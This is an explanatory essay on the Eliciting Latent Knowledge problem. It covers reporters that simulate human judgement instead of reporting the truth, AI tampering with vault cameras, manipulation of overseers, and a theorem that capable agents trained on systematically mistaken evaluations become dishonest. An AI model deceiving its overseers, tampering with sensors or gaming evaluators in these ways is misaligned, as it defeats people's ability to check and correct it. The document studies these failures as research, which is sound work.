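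Christiano and colleagues want these answers because they care less about identity than about why things look normal. A chair usually looks the same because chairs left alone don't change much, but after a swap it looks the same only because someone made sure the replacement matched. An AI without the concept of a persisting object can still represent this difference if its model distinguishes the two histories. So a word that names nothing in the AI's model can still have a translation if the model contains what the word was used to explain.

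### Extending a concept from easy cases

In all of these cases, a person had to judge what the overseer's word should mean in unfamiliar circumstances. There is an argument that, to learn this from easy examples and never make a dangerous mistake, an automatic method would need information that the examples do not contain.

The argument starts with a question that has a definite answer in every case under discussion, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The overseer chooses an easy set of cases that they can recognise and answer perfectly. From labelled cases in this set, the method must produce a reporter that meets two requirements. The reporter must never answer yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The second requirement is there because a system that memorised the labels and otherwise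 said no would satisfy the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first reporter says yes to some case outside the easy set, and this answer must be correct.
2. The overseer can therefore add the case to the easy set, as if they had labelled it themselves.
3. They train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and apply the method to the larger set. If they combine the reporters and accept a yes from any of them, the combination still never says yes wrongly.
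4. If there is always some predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, the process can't get stuck until it has covered all of them.
5. A limited set of easy examples has then determined the right answers to cases that nobody understands.

The last step looks suspicious because people often extend a concept by asking what they want it for. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event separate licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then meet a foreign pilot with years of experience but no local licence. The facts about the pilot don't settle which group they belong in. Or suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs look healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would bother nobody. To be safe in both cases, a method would seem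 to need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds, but the labels only answer factual questions. The method could refuse to extend a concept too far, but it would seem to need the same knowledge to decide when to stop.

Nobody has turned this into a proof of impossibility. Such a proof would apply only to automatic methods with a safety guarantee, and people could still work out part by part what a network represents.

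The fourth step is the easiest to reject. Repeating the method can't create information, so whatever the last reporter gets right must already follow from the original labels and whatever the predictors contribute. If these contain too little, the process stops early. A method that covers only some hard cases would still be useful. The process also depends on perfect safety. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong yes, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without a mistake would be about 37%.

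A shorter version of the argument omits the repetition. If two possible worlds have the same labels for all the easy cases but different answers for some new case, no method that sees only the labels can be right in both, so a safe method must always answer no in the new case. But this argument would also rule out ordinary learning. Labelled photographs of cats and dogs never prove that the labels were about cats and dogs, yet people and machines learn the difference, because they don't treat all the rules that fit the labels as equally likely.

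The same reply applies to the 2⁵²⁴ functions. Suppose the overseer's word must stand for one of 1,000 quantities that the predictor already uses. Ten yes-or-no labels can then be enough to find it, if each one rules out half of the remaining candidates. The predictor has already learned these quantities from a lot of unlabelled sensor data, so the labels only have to pick one out. This makes learning possible, but any safety guarantee then depends on the assumption that the right quantity is among the 1,000.

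The argument about values is also weaker if the reporter may call a case ambiguous. A planner could then look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, and nobody would have to decide what to say about a diamond ground to dust. But an overseer who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog, since an autopsy would show normal organs. This overseer lacks a concept, so they can't label such cases ambiguous. They could still find out what was wrong if they thought to ask whether the dog will be able to eat.

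### Restrictions on the mapping

Matching words by causal role is the strongest reply to the objection that some words have no translation. "Miasma" can then stand for the usual cause of a cluster of illness, and "the same chair" for the usual reason that a chair's appearance doesn't change. This leaves vague how much of a word's role has to survive and which causes count as usual. Causal role alone also does little to rule out extra translations, because Sutter and colleagues prove that a sufficiently complicated map can match any causal structure.

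A preference for simple maps reduces that excess and supplies some of the information that the labels lack. There is some evidence that simplicity indicates what a network has really learned. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the maps needed for a perfect score became less complex as the language models were trained. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy once non-linear maps are allowed. A strict limit on complexity could also exclude the right translation if the AI's picture of the world is very different from the overseer's.

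The third restriction is that the reading must pick out something the predictor uses. Geiger and colleagues, following earlier philosophical work, say that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. This excludes dictionaries built to order, but not the weight sensor, because the predictor uses both *w* and *d*. The weight helps predict the sensor's next reading, while the presence of a diamond also helps predict what a jeweller would find. A good translation of "diamond" should therefore support the predictions people would make from a diamond's presence, including in situations nobody has tested. As with miasma, it is unclear how many of those predictions have to match. Geiger and colleagues think the right restrictions may differ markedly between kinds of system and task, so a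 restriction that works for language models might not suit the predictor in a vault.

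## Whether overseers need new concepts or only honest answers to familiar questions

These restrictions apply to words the overseer already has. An overseer may have no word for the transistor effect, so a reporter could translate the overseer's whole vocabulary correctly and never mention it. Christiano and colleagues accept this and think honest answers to familiar questions may be enough to keep people safe. Several researchers at Google DeepMind argue that people and machines will need new words to understand each other.

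### Familiar questions about unfamiliar causes

Under narrow elicitation, the overseer can't learn about some important events because the overseer has no way to ask about them. Christiano and colleagues think this may be tolerable because securing a good future resembles guarding a diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can work out later what they want. Checking that people are safe also shouldn't involve borderline cases, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

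The overseer's main question is why people look safe on camera. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the same footage could also show a moving picture, automata built to look human, actors pretending to be happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

As with the replaced chair, each of these other histories looks normal only because somebody did extra work. So the overseer can ask whether the woman on the screen looks like yesterday's woman because people don't change much in a day, or because someone kidnapped her and chose a double to match. Anyone can understand that question, even if the method of replacement is exotic.

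The overseer only needs to learn that the ordinary explanation is false, so the AI doesn't have to explain the method. Christiano and colleagues would accept an answer such as "something beyond your ken happened", or even "it happened by chance", where "chance" covers everything the human treats as noise. An unfamiliar cause isn't by itself a reason to reject a plan, since people might really be safe for reasons nobody understands. The reporter has to distinguish that case from one where everybody is dead and an equally mysterious cause makes the footage look fine.

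Christiano and colleagues give an example of when a familiar answer is enough. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. People can explain his choice only as random. If tiny machines in his brain made him say 7 by altering the electrical field in a neuron, Christiano and colleagues would still accept "randomness" as the answer. They treat the chemistry of the machines like the chemistry of neurons, which the overseer doesn't understand either.

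Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. This time people can explain his answer: he knows the capital and tends to be honest. That explanation corresponds to some real mechanism in his brain, even if nobody knows how it works. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer, it is plainly false that he said Paris because he learned it in school. The overseer doesn't know about the machines in either case, but they make a familiar statement false only in the second.

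An overseer can also trace causes instead of asking a question that has no clear answer. Suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the overseer asks where the object on the plate came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. This chain eventually leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled the atoms itself, the chain immediately leads to something the overseer does not understand.

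This test would reject a synthetic strawberry identical to a real one. That seems too strict for strawberries, but it may be an acceptable drawback when the test is applied to people.

### Leaving the hard questions to wiser people

An overseer can't decide what should happen in the distant future by asking familiar questions about the next day. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose that the overseer judge only the near future and choose someone to judge the rest. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. Each option leads to a slightly different version of the overseer tomorrow. The overseer might ask the reporter about both and learn that one ate dinner and the other missed it. The overseer would then probably prefer to leave later decisions to the one who ate.

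The chosen person is labeled *H*₁. The AI predicts whom *H*₁ would choose from all the possible futures it is considering, and labels that person *H*₂. It continues through *H*₃, *H*₄ and so on for a long time, then picks the action it expects the last person to like best. Each person in the chain has to judge only the next step. People far along the chain may have concepts that today's overseer lacks, and can use them to judge the distant future.

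People can rationally plan for discoveries they can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) modeled people who expect to learn things they can't now imagine. Such a person assigns a probability to discovering an unknown consequence. She also assigns a value to such consequences, though she can't describe them and they may not exist.

Small mistakes at each step could still lead the chain to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people always depend on their later selves to reach good conclusions. They also don't expect any AI to predict the views of distant people in detail. It would mostly need to know that those people will want to be safe and to have resources and influence they can use as they see fit. The plan assumes that keeping people safe is relatively easy even while the AI competes for influence, and that postponing most large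 decisions is acceptable.

### Manipulation that no daily check reveals

Someone could interfere with the chain without causing any harm the overseer would notice. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips to be made. A person watches the marketer's ten-second advertisement, and five years later decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. On every day of those five years, the person could truthfully report that they had eaten and that nobody had shot them. A virus that slowly changed people's values could have a similar effect.

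Narrow elicitation doesn't catch this, for the same reason it allows "randomness" as the explanation for Bob's 7. The advertisement works through a process the viewer doesn't model, so the reporter may describe its effect as chance. Christiano and colleagues say the training strategies they explored probably couldn't produce a reporter that warns about such manipulation. They hope to avoid the problem another way, which relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it.

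Before watching, the viewer has no reason to prefer one harmless-looking advertisement to another. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and only the marketer's would turn the viewer into a paperclip enthusiast. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The enthusiast would rate a world full of paperclips at +10, and each of the other 999 possible viewers would rate it at −1. The average is

(10 − 999) / 1,000 ≈ −0.99

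If the AI acts on the average, it won't help make the paperclips, even though the actual viewer wants them. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even know that it was manipulative.

An AI could also manipulate people into being satisfied with its work. Christiano and colleagues propose that people in one possible future evaluate another, so that the AI couldn't improve its score by changing the people it was supposed to serve.

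The average is hard to compute when the advertisement comes from a rival AI, because the defending AI has to estimate what else the rival might have done. It can also give the wrong answer. If people slowly lose their reason in almost any atmosphere except the one they are used to, an average over many atmospheres would favour the conclusions of people who have gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would add a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to. A person or an AI must then judge which changes in those conditions matter, and the overseer may lack the concepts to check that judgement.

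### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* starts from a set *H* of human concepts and a set *M* of machine concepts. People and machines share the concepts in *M* ∩ *H*, only people have those in *H* − *M*, and only machines have those in *M* − *H*. The paper's example of a machine-only concept is whatever general idea lay behind move 37 in the second game of Go that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, and according to the paper nobody has yet identified the idea.

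The paper also argues that the concepts people and machines seem to share may not be the same. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name, such as sentiment with a subscript *M*, would remind people that the machine's version may differ from theirs in ways they haven't discovered. People can also use a new word in ordinary sentences and combine it with other words, which is hard to do with a diagram of a network.

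One objection is that people already have all the words they need. The paper concedes that existing words can probably describe any new concept if the description is long enough, but compares this to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. The concession matters a lot because, on Elliott's definition of awareness, a person who has all the component concepts isn't unaware of the whole. For example, someone could explain the transistor effect to an overseer who knows what electric currents and computer memory are, but the explanation has to come from someone who already understands the effect.

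Another objection is that the gap will close as models grow. The paper argues that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen it, since people by definition don't know how to do what such machines do. It also accepts that naming a concept doesn't make people understand it. A person can learn a new concept only if it is close enough to what they already know for them to grasp it with help.

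### Giving a language model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well a language model can learn such words. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and adjusted only that word's embedding. For each concept, they built 2,100 training examples from 700 questions. Each question ended with a request for an answer of the new kind, which the example answers illustrated.

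They then tried the word on 100 new questions. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the example answers for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. Using the new word closed 98% of that gap.

The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as involving "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no descriptions. To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. To produce the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model condense the replies into one instruction.

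| Concept | Gap closed by the new word | By the longer description | By the best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

(Figures above 100% mean that Gemma went further than the examples.)

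Some of the synonyms worked only on machines. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. So a word can pass the test because it has the right effect on a model, even if it tells a human reader almost nothing.

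Nearly all the concepts in the experiment were ones people already had and taught to the machine, whereas an overseer would gain more from learning the machine's concepts. The closest to a machine's concept was an answer to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt. People therefore gain some control over this property, but they don't learn what makes an answer probable.

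Gemma could also read the new words but not write them, because the researchers restricted its output to the original vocabulary. An overseer could use such a word in a question, but the model couldn't use it to warn the overseer. Training a new word also requires examples, and nobody could collect examples of the transistor attack without already being able to recognise it. Tools that turn a network's internal activity directly into text might avoid the need to collect such examples.

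### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

In an experiment with chess, the teaching went from machine to human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They defined a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. Suppose AlphaZero compares its preferred line of play with an inferior one, and let *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ be its internal activity after *t* moves of each. The researchers looked for a list of numbers *v*, with as little in it as possible, such that

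*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

Such a *v* measures something that is at least as strong in the preferred line at every step.

The researchers then kept a candidate concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked it but could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them consistently better than human games did.

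Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts, almost always with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to find the best move unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
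|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles correct to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. Even with the larger error, the gain is unlikely to be pure luck.

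It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that studying the solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group for the grandmasters, whereas it compared the AI students with others trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing. Chess players already have names for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen, so the grandmaster may have missed the combination without lacking a concept.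 Schut and colleagues count both new combinations and new concepts as superhuman knowledge, and admit that it may not be obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

The grandmasters also had good reason to trust AlphaZero, which plays better than any human, so it was sensible to count a puzzle as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. An overseer who learned a concept by copying an AI's answers would first need some reason to think the answers were honest.

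Other evidence also suggests that strong chess programs move away from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. This supports the claim that machines have concepts of their own, though it might still be possible to answer familiar questions from the early layers.

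### How beliefs should change when a concept arrives

An overseer who learns a new concept has to fit it into their existing beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't explain how, because it only rules out possibilities the overseer had already considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for adding new possibilities.

They describe a state of the world by what would result from each available action. With two actions and two possible results, there are 2² = 4 states. If someone discovers a third result, there are 3² = 9, and if she discovers a third action instead, there are 2³ = 8. When she discovers a new result, the rule for any two old states *s* and *s*′ that she considered possible is

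P_new(*s*) / P_new(*s*′) = P_old(*s*) / P_old(*s*′)

When a discovery adds new states, the old states lose probability in proportion, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. Karni and Vierø derive this from assumptions about choice. The most important one is that a discovery doesn't change a decision maker's preferences between options that differ only in the old states.

One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not landing on an unknown continent. Suppose he gave the first three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Someone then suggests the continent, and he gives it 0.2. The rule multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8, making them 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. If he later ruled out the continent, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original three probabilities, which is why the rule is called reverse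 Bayesianism. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the continent should get.

Some concepts split every old state in two instead of adding new states beside the old ones. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks *p* is twice as likely as not-*p* and then becomes aware of *q*. She might now give probability 3/6 to *p* with *q* and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations. Her total for *p* is 4/6, still twice her total for not-*p*.

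The transistor effect is a concept of this kind. The table starts with the overseer's probabilities before they see any footage. Its last two columns show one way to divide those probabilities after the overseer learns that the effect is possible.

| State | Before the concept | After, with the effect | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, clean footage | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.49995 |
| Gone, clean footage | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 |
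| Gone, theft visible | 0.49995 | 0 | 0.49995 |

Each row still has the same total, so when the overseer sees clean footage, the odds that the diamond is safe remain 10,000 to 1. An overseer who gains the missing concept and follows the rule will therefore give the same wrong answer with the same confidence until they learn more about this plan.

The concept does let them use that further information. If they learn that the effect will occur, only the "with the effect" column remains, and the probability that the diamond is safe falls to 0.5.

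Schipper sees no clear reason to keep the old ratios when the set of possibilities behind them turns out to be incomplete, and this objection applies well to the vault. The overseer trusted the camera at 10,000 to 1 because they had never thought of the transistor effect. Once they discover it, they might sensibly trust cameras less, even before learning anything about this plan. Schipper thinks the rule is more plausible for discoveries that don't transform a person's outlook.

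He also shows that a slight doubt about one's old beliefs can upset the ratios. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a belief that makes *p* and not-*p* equally likely, and gives 1% to an alternative that makes *p* twice as likely as not-*p*. She acts on whichever belief she trusts most. After she becomes aware of *q*, she may have 100 ways to extend the first belief, each with 0.99% if she divides her confidence evenly. If the alternative has only one extension, it keeps the full 1%, so she switches to it. Each extension obeys the rule, but the odds she acts on have gone from 1:1 to 2:1.

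A discovery can also rule out old possibilities, as Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow in a later version of the theory.

### Harms without a familiar description

Narrow elicitation can protect people from a harm only if the harm shows up in familiar terms early enough for someone to prevent it. Many exotic harms do, including the transistor attack and the mirror-image dog. New concepts would make it easier to think of the right questions in advance, but honest answers to familiar questions could be enough.

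The paperclip advertisement is a harder case. The victim can say what is wrong in words anyone understands ("someone changed my values in a way I would have rejected"), but no familiar event distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mind. The overseer must therefore either rely on the average over possible advertisements or learn what the marketer knows. Learning it from examples would be difficult, because the people who were manipulated don't think they were.

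Each side concedes a point to the other. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* grants that a long enough description in existing words can probably express any concept, which suggests that people could describe any harm once somebody understood it. Christiano and colleagues, who want to rely on existing concepts for now, say that people may need new ones to decide whether an alien form of life has moral value. If it does, destroying it could be a terrible wrong that today's overseer would not discover by asking questions, even if the AI answered them all honestly. The plan to defer to wiser people would prevent this only if the AI could foresee their objection.

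## Why better training labels do not rule out the human simulator

Narrow elicitation needs a reporter that answers familiar questions honestly, but the labels people can give on easy cases fit the human simulator as well as the direct translator. One remedy would be to collect labels on cases where the two disagree and somebody knows the right answer. Christiano and colleagues consider four sources of labels, and for each they describe a bad reporter that would still fit the labels.

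| Who supplies the labels | Concepts they can use | Bad reporter that fits the labels |
|---|---|---|
| People watching the footage | Ordinary human concepts | Concludes what a viewer would conclude |
| The person who planned the tampering | Ordinary human concepts | Makes the best inferences it can with human concepts |
| People taught by AI assistants | Human concepts plus whatever the assistants can teach | Makes the best inferences it can with the larger set |
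| People who adopt the best-predicting model | That model's concepts, which may not include "diamond" | As in the row above, since nobody can use the new model to label where the diamond is |

### Labels from people watching

In the simplest scheme, people see the footage and the actions, and label a case only when they are confident. Many reporters fit such labels, including one that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues ignore reporters like that because they expect realistic training methods to avoid them. The human simulator is a more serious candidate because it reproduces the process that generated the labels.

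Language models show a similar ambiguity. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples of claims that were obviously true or false, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true.

Mistaken labels make things worse because they favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. The overseer could penalize an answer only when a person is sure that some alternative is better, so that the translator isn't penalized for failing to copy people's arbitrary habits. An AI critic could point out how a confident label might be wrong, and people could then decline to label that case. The overseer could also look for the few examples that most affect the reporter's answers in puzzling situations,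 and recheck or discard them.

The more labels the reporter needs, the more careful people have to be. Producing a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion, but if the reporter can learn from 10,000 labels, any rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough.

Both reporters fit even perfect labels equally well, so Christiano and colleagues don't think labelling mistakes are the main obstacle. A training method that favoured the translator would probably tolerate a few mistakes. By their account, Yudkowsky puts more weight on data quality and expects flaws in the data to cause trouble once AI is powerful enough.

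### Labels from the person who planned the trick

A person who plans a deception knows more about it than the people watching. So the overseer could ask a trusted human operator to run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened.

In the earlier example, the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and an observer considers only three. If the operator builds a plan around number 9, and all the vulnerabilities are equally likely to come to mind, the observer has a 3% chance of considering it. A reporter that imitates the observer will get most of these cases wrong, so training on the operator's labels will penalize it.

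The operator and the observer have the same concepts, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. This suggests that a bad reporter could reason with human concepts but search much more thoroughly than any observer, checking all hundred vulnerabilities.

No reporter could reason perfectly with human concepts in every case. For instance, an operator might encrypt a message, and an equally clever observer could take exponentially long to recover the text. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a reporter that makes the best inferences it can with those concepts. If the operator exploits a vulnerability and the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage, the predictor has presumably identified the vulnerability. The reporter can then identify it too, given enough compute for the search. If the predictor fails to identify the vulnerability, the direct translator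 also gives the wrong answer. The operator's label doesn't favour the direct translator over this reporter in either case.

The overseer could have many operators each label what they understand best. That would pool everything people know, but it still wouldn't cover the transistor attack, which relies on physics that none of them understand.

If the AI later uses that attack, a reporter trained to predict the operator's label has to work out how an operator came to choose such a plan. The operator may have found it by luck, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a worse explanation may be more likely, such as that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the operator's decisions. The operator's label does not reliably reveal the tampering in either case.

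### Labels from people taught by AI

AI assistants could try to teach people any concepts they lack. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, including reading, arguing and running experiments. AI could make this much faster. An operator who had learned about the transistor effect could use it deliberately and label the result, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts would get that case wrong.

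The assistants might themselves be dishonest. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, such as iterated amplification and debate between AI systems. Both roughly aim to break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, but object that the teaching may take too many resources.

The predictor acquires its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its prediction errors, whether or not anyone can make sense of the adjustments. People change their picture of the world in steps they can follow. There is no obvious reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge, and either one might need less for a particular piece of knowledge.

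Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They think the second could well be much more expensive to train. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles may be a small example of the same gap. They still missed about half of the new puzzles, though they had seen only a few examples of each concept.

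Because a solution to ELK is allowed to use only slightly more computation than the vault's AI needs, the lessons have to stop when that extra computation runs out. The bad reporter then makes the best inferences it can with everything people have learned by then. Neither the overseer nor the assistants can find a training question that it gets wrong. It fails later, if the AI tampers with the camera in a way that depends on something nobody had time to learn.

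This counterexample assumes that teaching people enough to label well would take too much work, which nobody has established. Christiano and colleagues concede that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. In their game, the breaker needs only a possible world where teaching takes too much work. An overseer choosing a method for a real system would want to know how likely that world is. If explanation turned out to take little work, labels from well-taught people could cover a great deal.

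### Labels from people who adopt the best model

The fourth proposal, imitative generalization, tries to close this gap by using an automatic search to choose what people should believe. A model learns to imitate how people, with AI help, would make predictions if they accepted a proposed change to their picture of the world. The search then looks for the change that leads to the best predictions, penalizing changes that people find implausible.

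In symbols, let *z* be a proposed change, and let *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* be the beginning and end of the *i*th recorded episode. The search looks for the *z* with the highest value of

log P_H(*z*) + log P_H(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *z*) + … + log P_H(*yₙ* | *xₙ*, *z*)

P_H(*z*) is how plausible people find the change, and each remaining term measures how well they would predict one episode after accepting it.

The best model may discard familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". If it kept them, people could operate the vault with it, label what happened, and catch the bad reporter from the previous round.

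The plausibility penalty may not prevent this, because it stays the same while the reward for better predictions grows with the data. Suppose people give a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ to a modest change that keeps "diamond" and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to a complete replacement. With logarithms to base 2, the replacement starts 980 bits behind. If it predicts each episode better by only 0.01 bits, it catches up after 98,000 episodes, and after a million it is 9,020 bits ahead. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

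People who adopt the replacement can forecast footage extremely well, but it isn't clear how they could use it to label anything except the footage. They have the variables that explain the transistor effect but no way to express where the diamond is in those variables, so they face the original translation problem again.

Christiano and colleagues are preparing for a world in which broad, incomprehensible models are extremely useful and somebody will build them. They therefore don't rely on the hope that gradient descent could be used only for narrow jobs, such as modeling transistors, so that people keep their own concepts for everything else.

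A person can understand a model more quickly than they could have invented it, so "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't conclude that the overseer is stuck. In its example, aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, enough computing power to run it, and a way to watch ourselves walking around inside it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program unaided, but with it running, they might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to familiar things. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it.

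For this to help with training, someone has to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any given model, and nobody has done so. Without that description, the overseer can only label some cases and search for a reporter that fits the labels, which may again produce a human simulator.

### A diagram of the training problem

The breaker had to invent a new bad reporter in each of these rounds. Friedl and colleagues prove a result that covers many training strategies at once. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with decision nodes and utility nodes added. The ordinary nodes, called chance nodes, stand for facts about the world. A decision node stands for an agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can see when it chooses. A utility node stands for the reward.

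In one example, an AI has to predict whether code is correct. Let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the AI's answer, and *E* the verdict of a human engineer. The reward *U* is 1 if *D* equals *E* and 0 otherwise. The diagram has no direct arrow from *Y* to *U*, so correctness can affect the reward only through the engineer.

A change of circumstances replaces the probabilities of some nodes. For example, code written to hide its faults might replace ordinary code. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function that takes a set of circumstances and returns a policy, which is a rule for answering given what the agent sees. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in every set of circumstances under consideration.

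### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the agent's best guess. More exactly, when someone asks about *Y*, the answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

P_A(*Y* = *y* | what the agent sees) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent sees)

where P_A gives the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world.

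An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a faulty model of the world. A football referee who trusts assistants with a 99% record lacks information, and can honestly make a false call on the rare occasion when they are wrong. A referee who wrongly believes that the assistants have taken bribes has a faulty model, and can honestly make false calls even if the assistants are never wrong. In the transistor attack, with the earlier illustrative numbers, the honest answer is that the diamond is gone, and this would be false one time in ten.

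Friedl and colleagues prove that, in almost all environments of a certain simple type, an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if the agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question. They also point out that rewarding true answers encourages honesty more widely. For example, if a video review checks every call and the referee earns a reward for each correct one, the referee's best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be right.

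In practice, training on the truth can also undermine training for honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a language model to admit its false answers. When the training admissions on hard questions that the model consistently got wrong were based on the truth, the model largely failed to become more honest in other settings. Basing those admissions on the model's own beliefs restored much of the effect.

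### Mistakes that a reporter can learn

An overseer has no infallible video review, so the reward depends on a fallible evaluator. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes from learnable ones. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, its best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say.

Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to a piece of code being faulty. If the engineer randomly gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the chance that they call this code faulty is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer, "faulty", still gets the highest average reward. Now suppose the engineer almost always overlooks this kind of fault, and the chance that they call the code faulty is only 0.2. The honest answer then gets an average reward of 0.2, and "correct" gets 0.8.

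Their Theorem 5.1 generalizes the second case. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because the answer that earns the most reward is the evaluator's and not its own best guess. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator. (An agent that performs perfectly only in training could still answer honestly elsewhere, but the labels give it no reason to.)

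Christiano and colleagues' warning about human error can be made more precise, since the dangerous errors are the systematic ones. A reporter can't predict random slips in new cases, so it gains nothing by trying to imitate them. An overseer who lacks a concept, however, makes systematic errors. For example, if the transistor attack appeared in the training data, an overseer unaware of it would label every successful attack "safe", and a capable reporter could learn to do the same.

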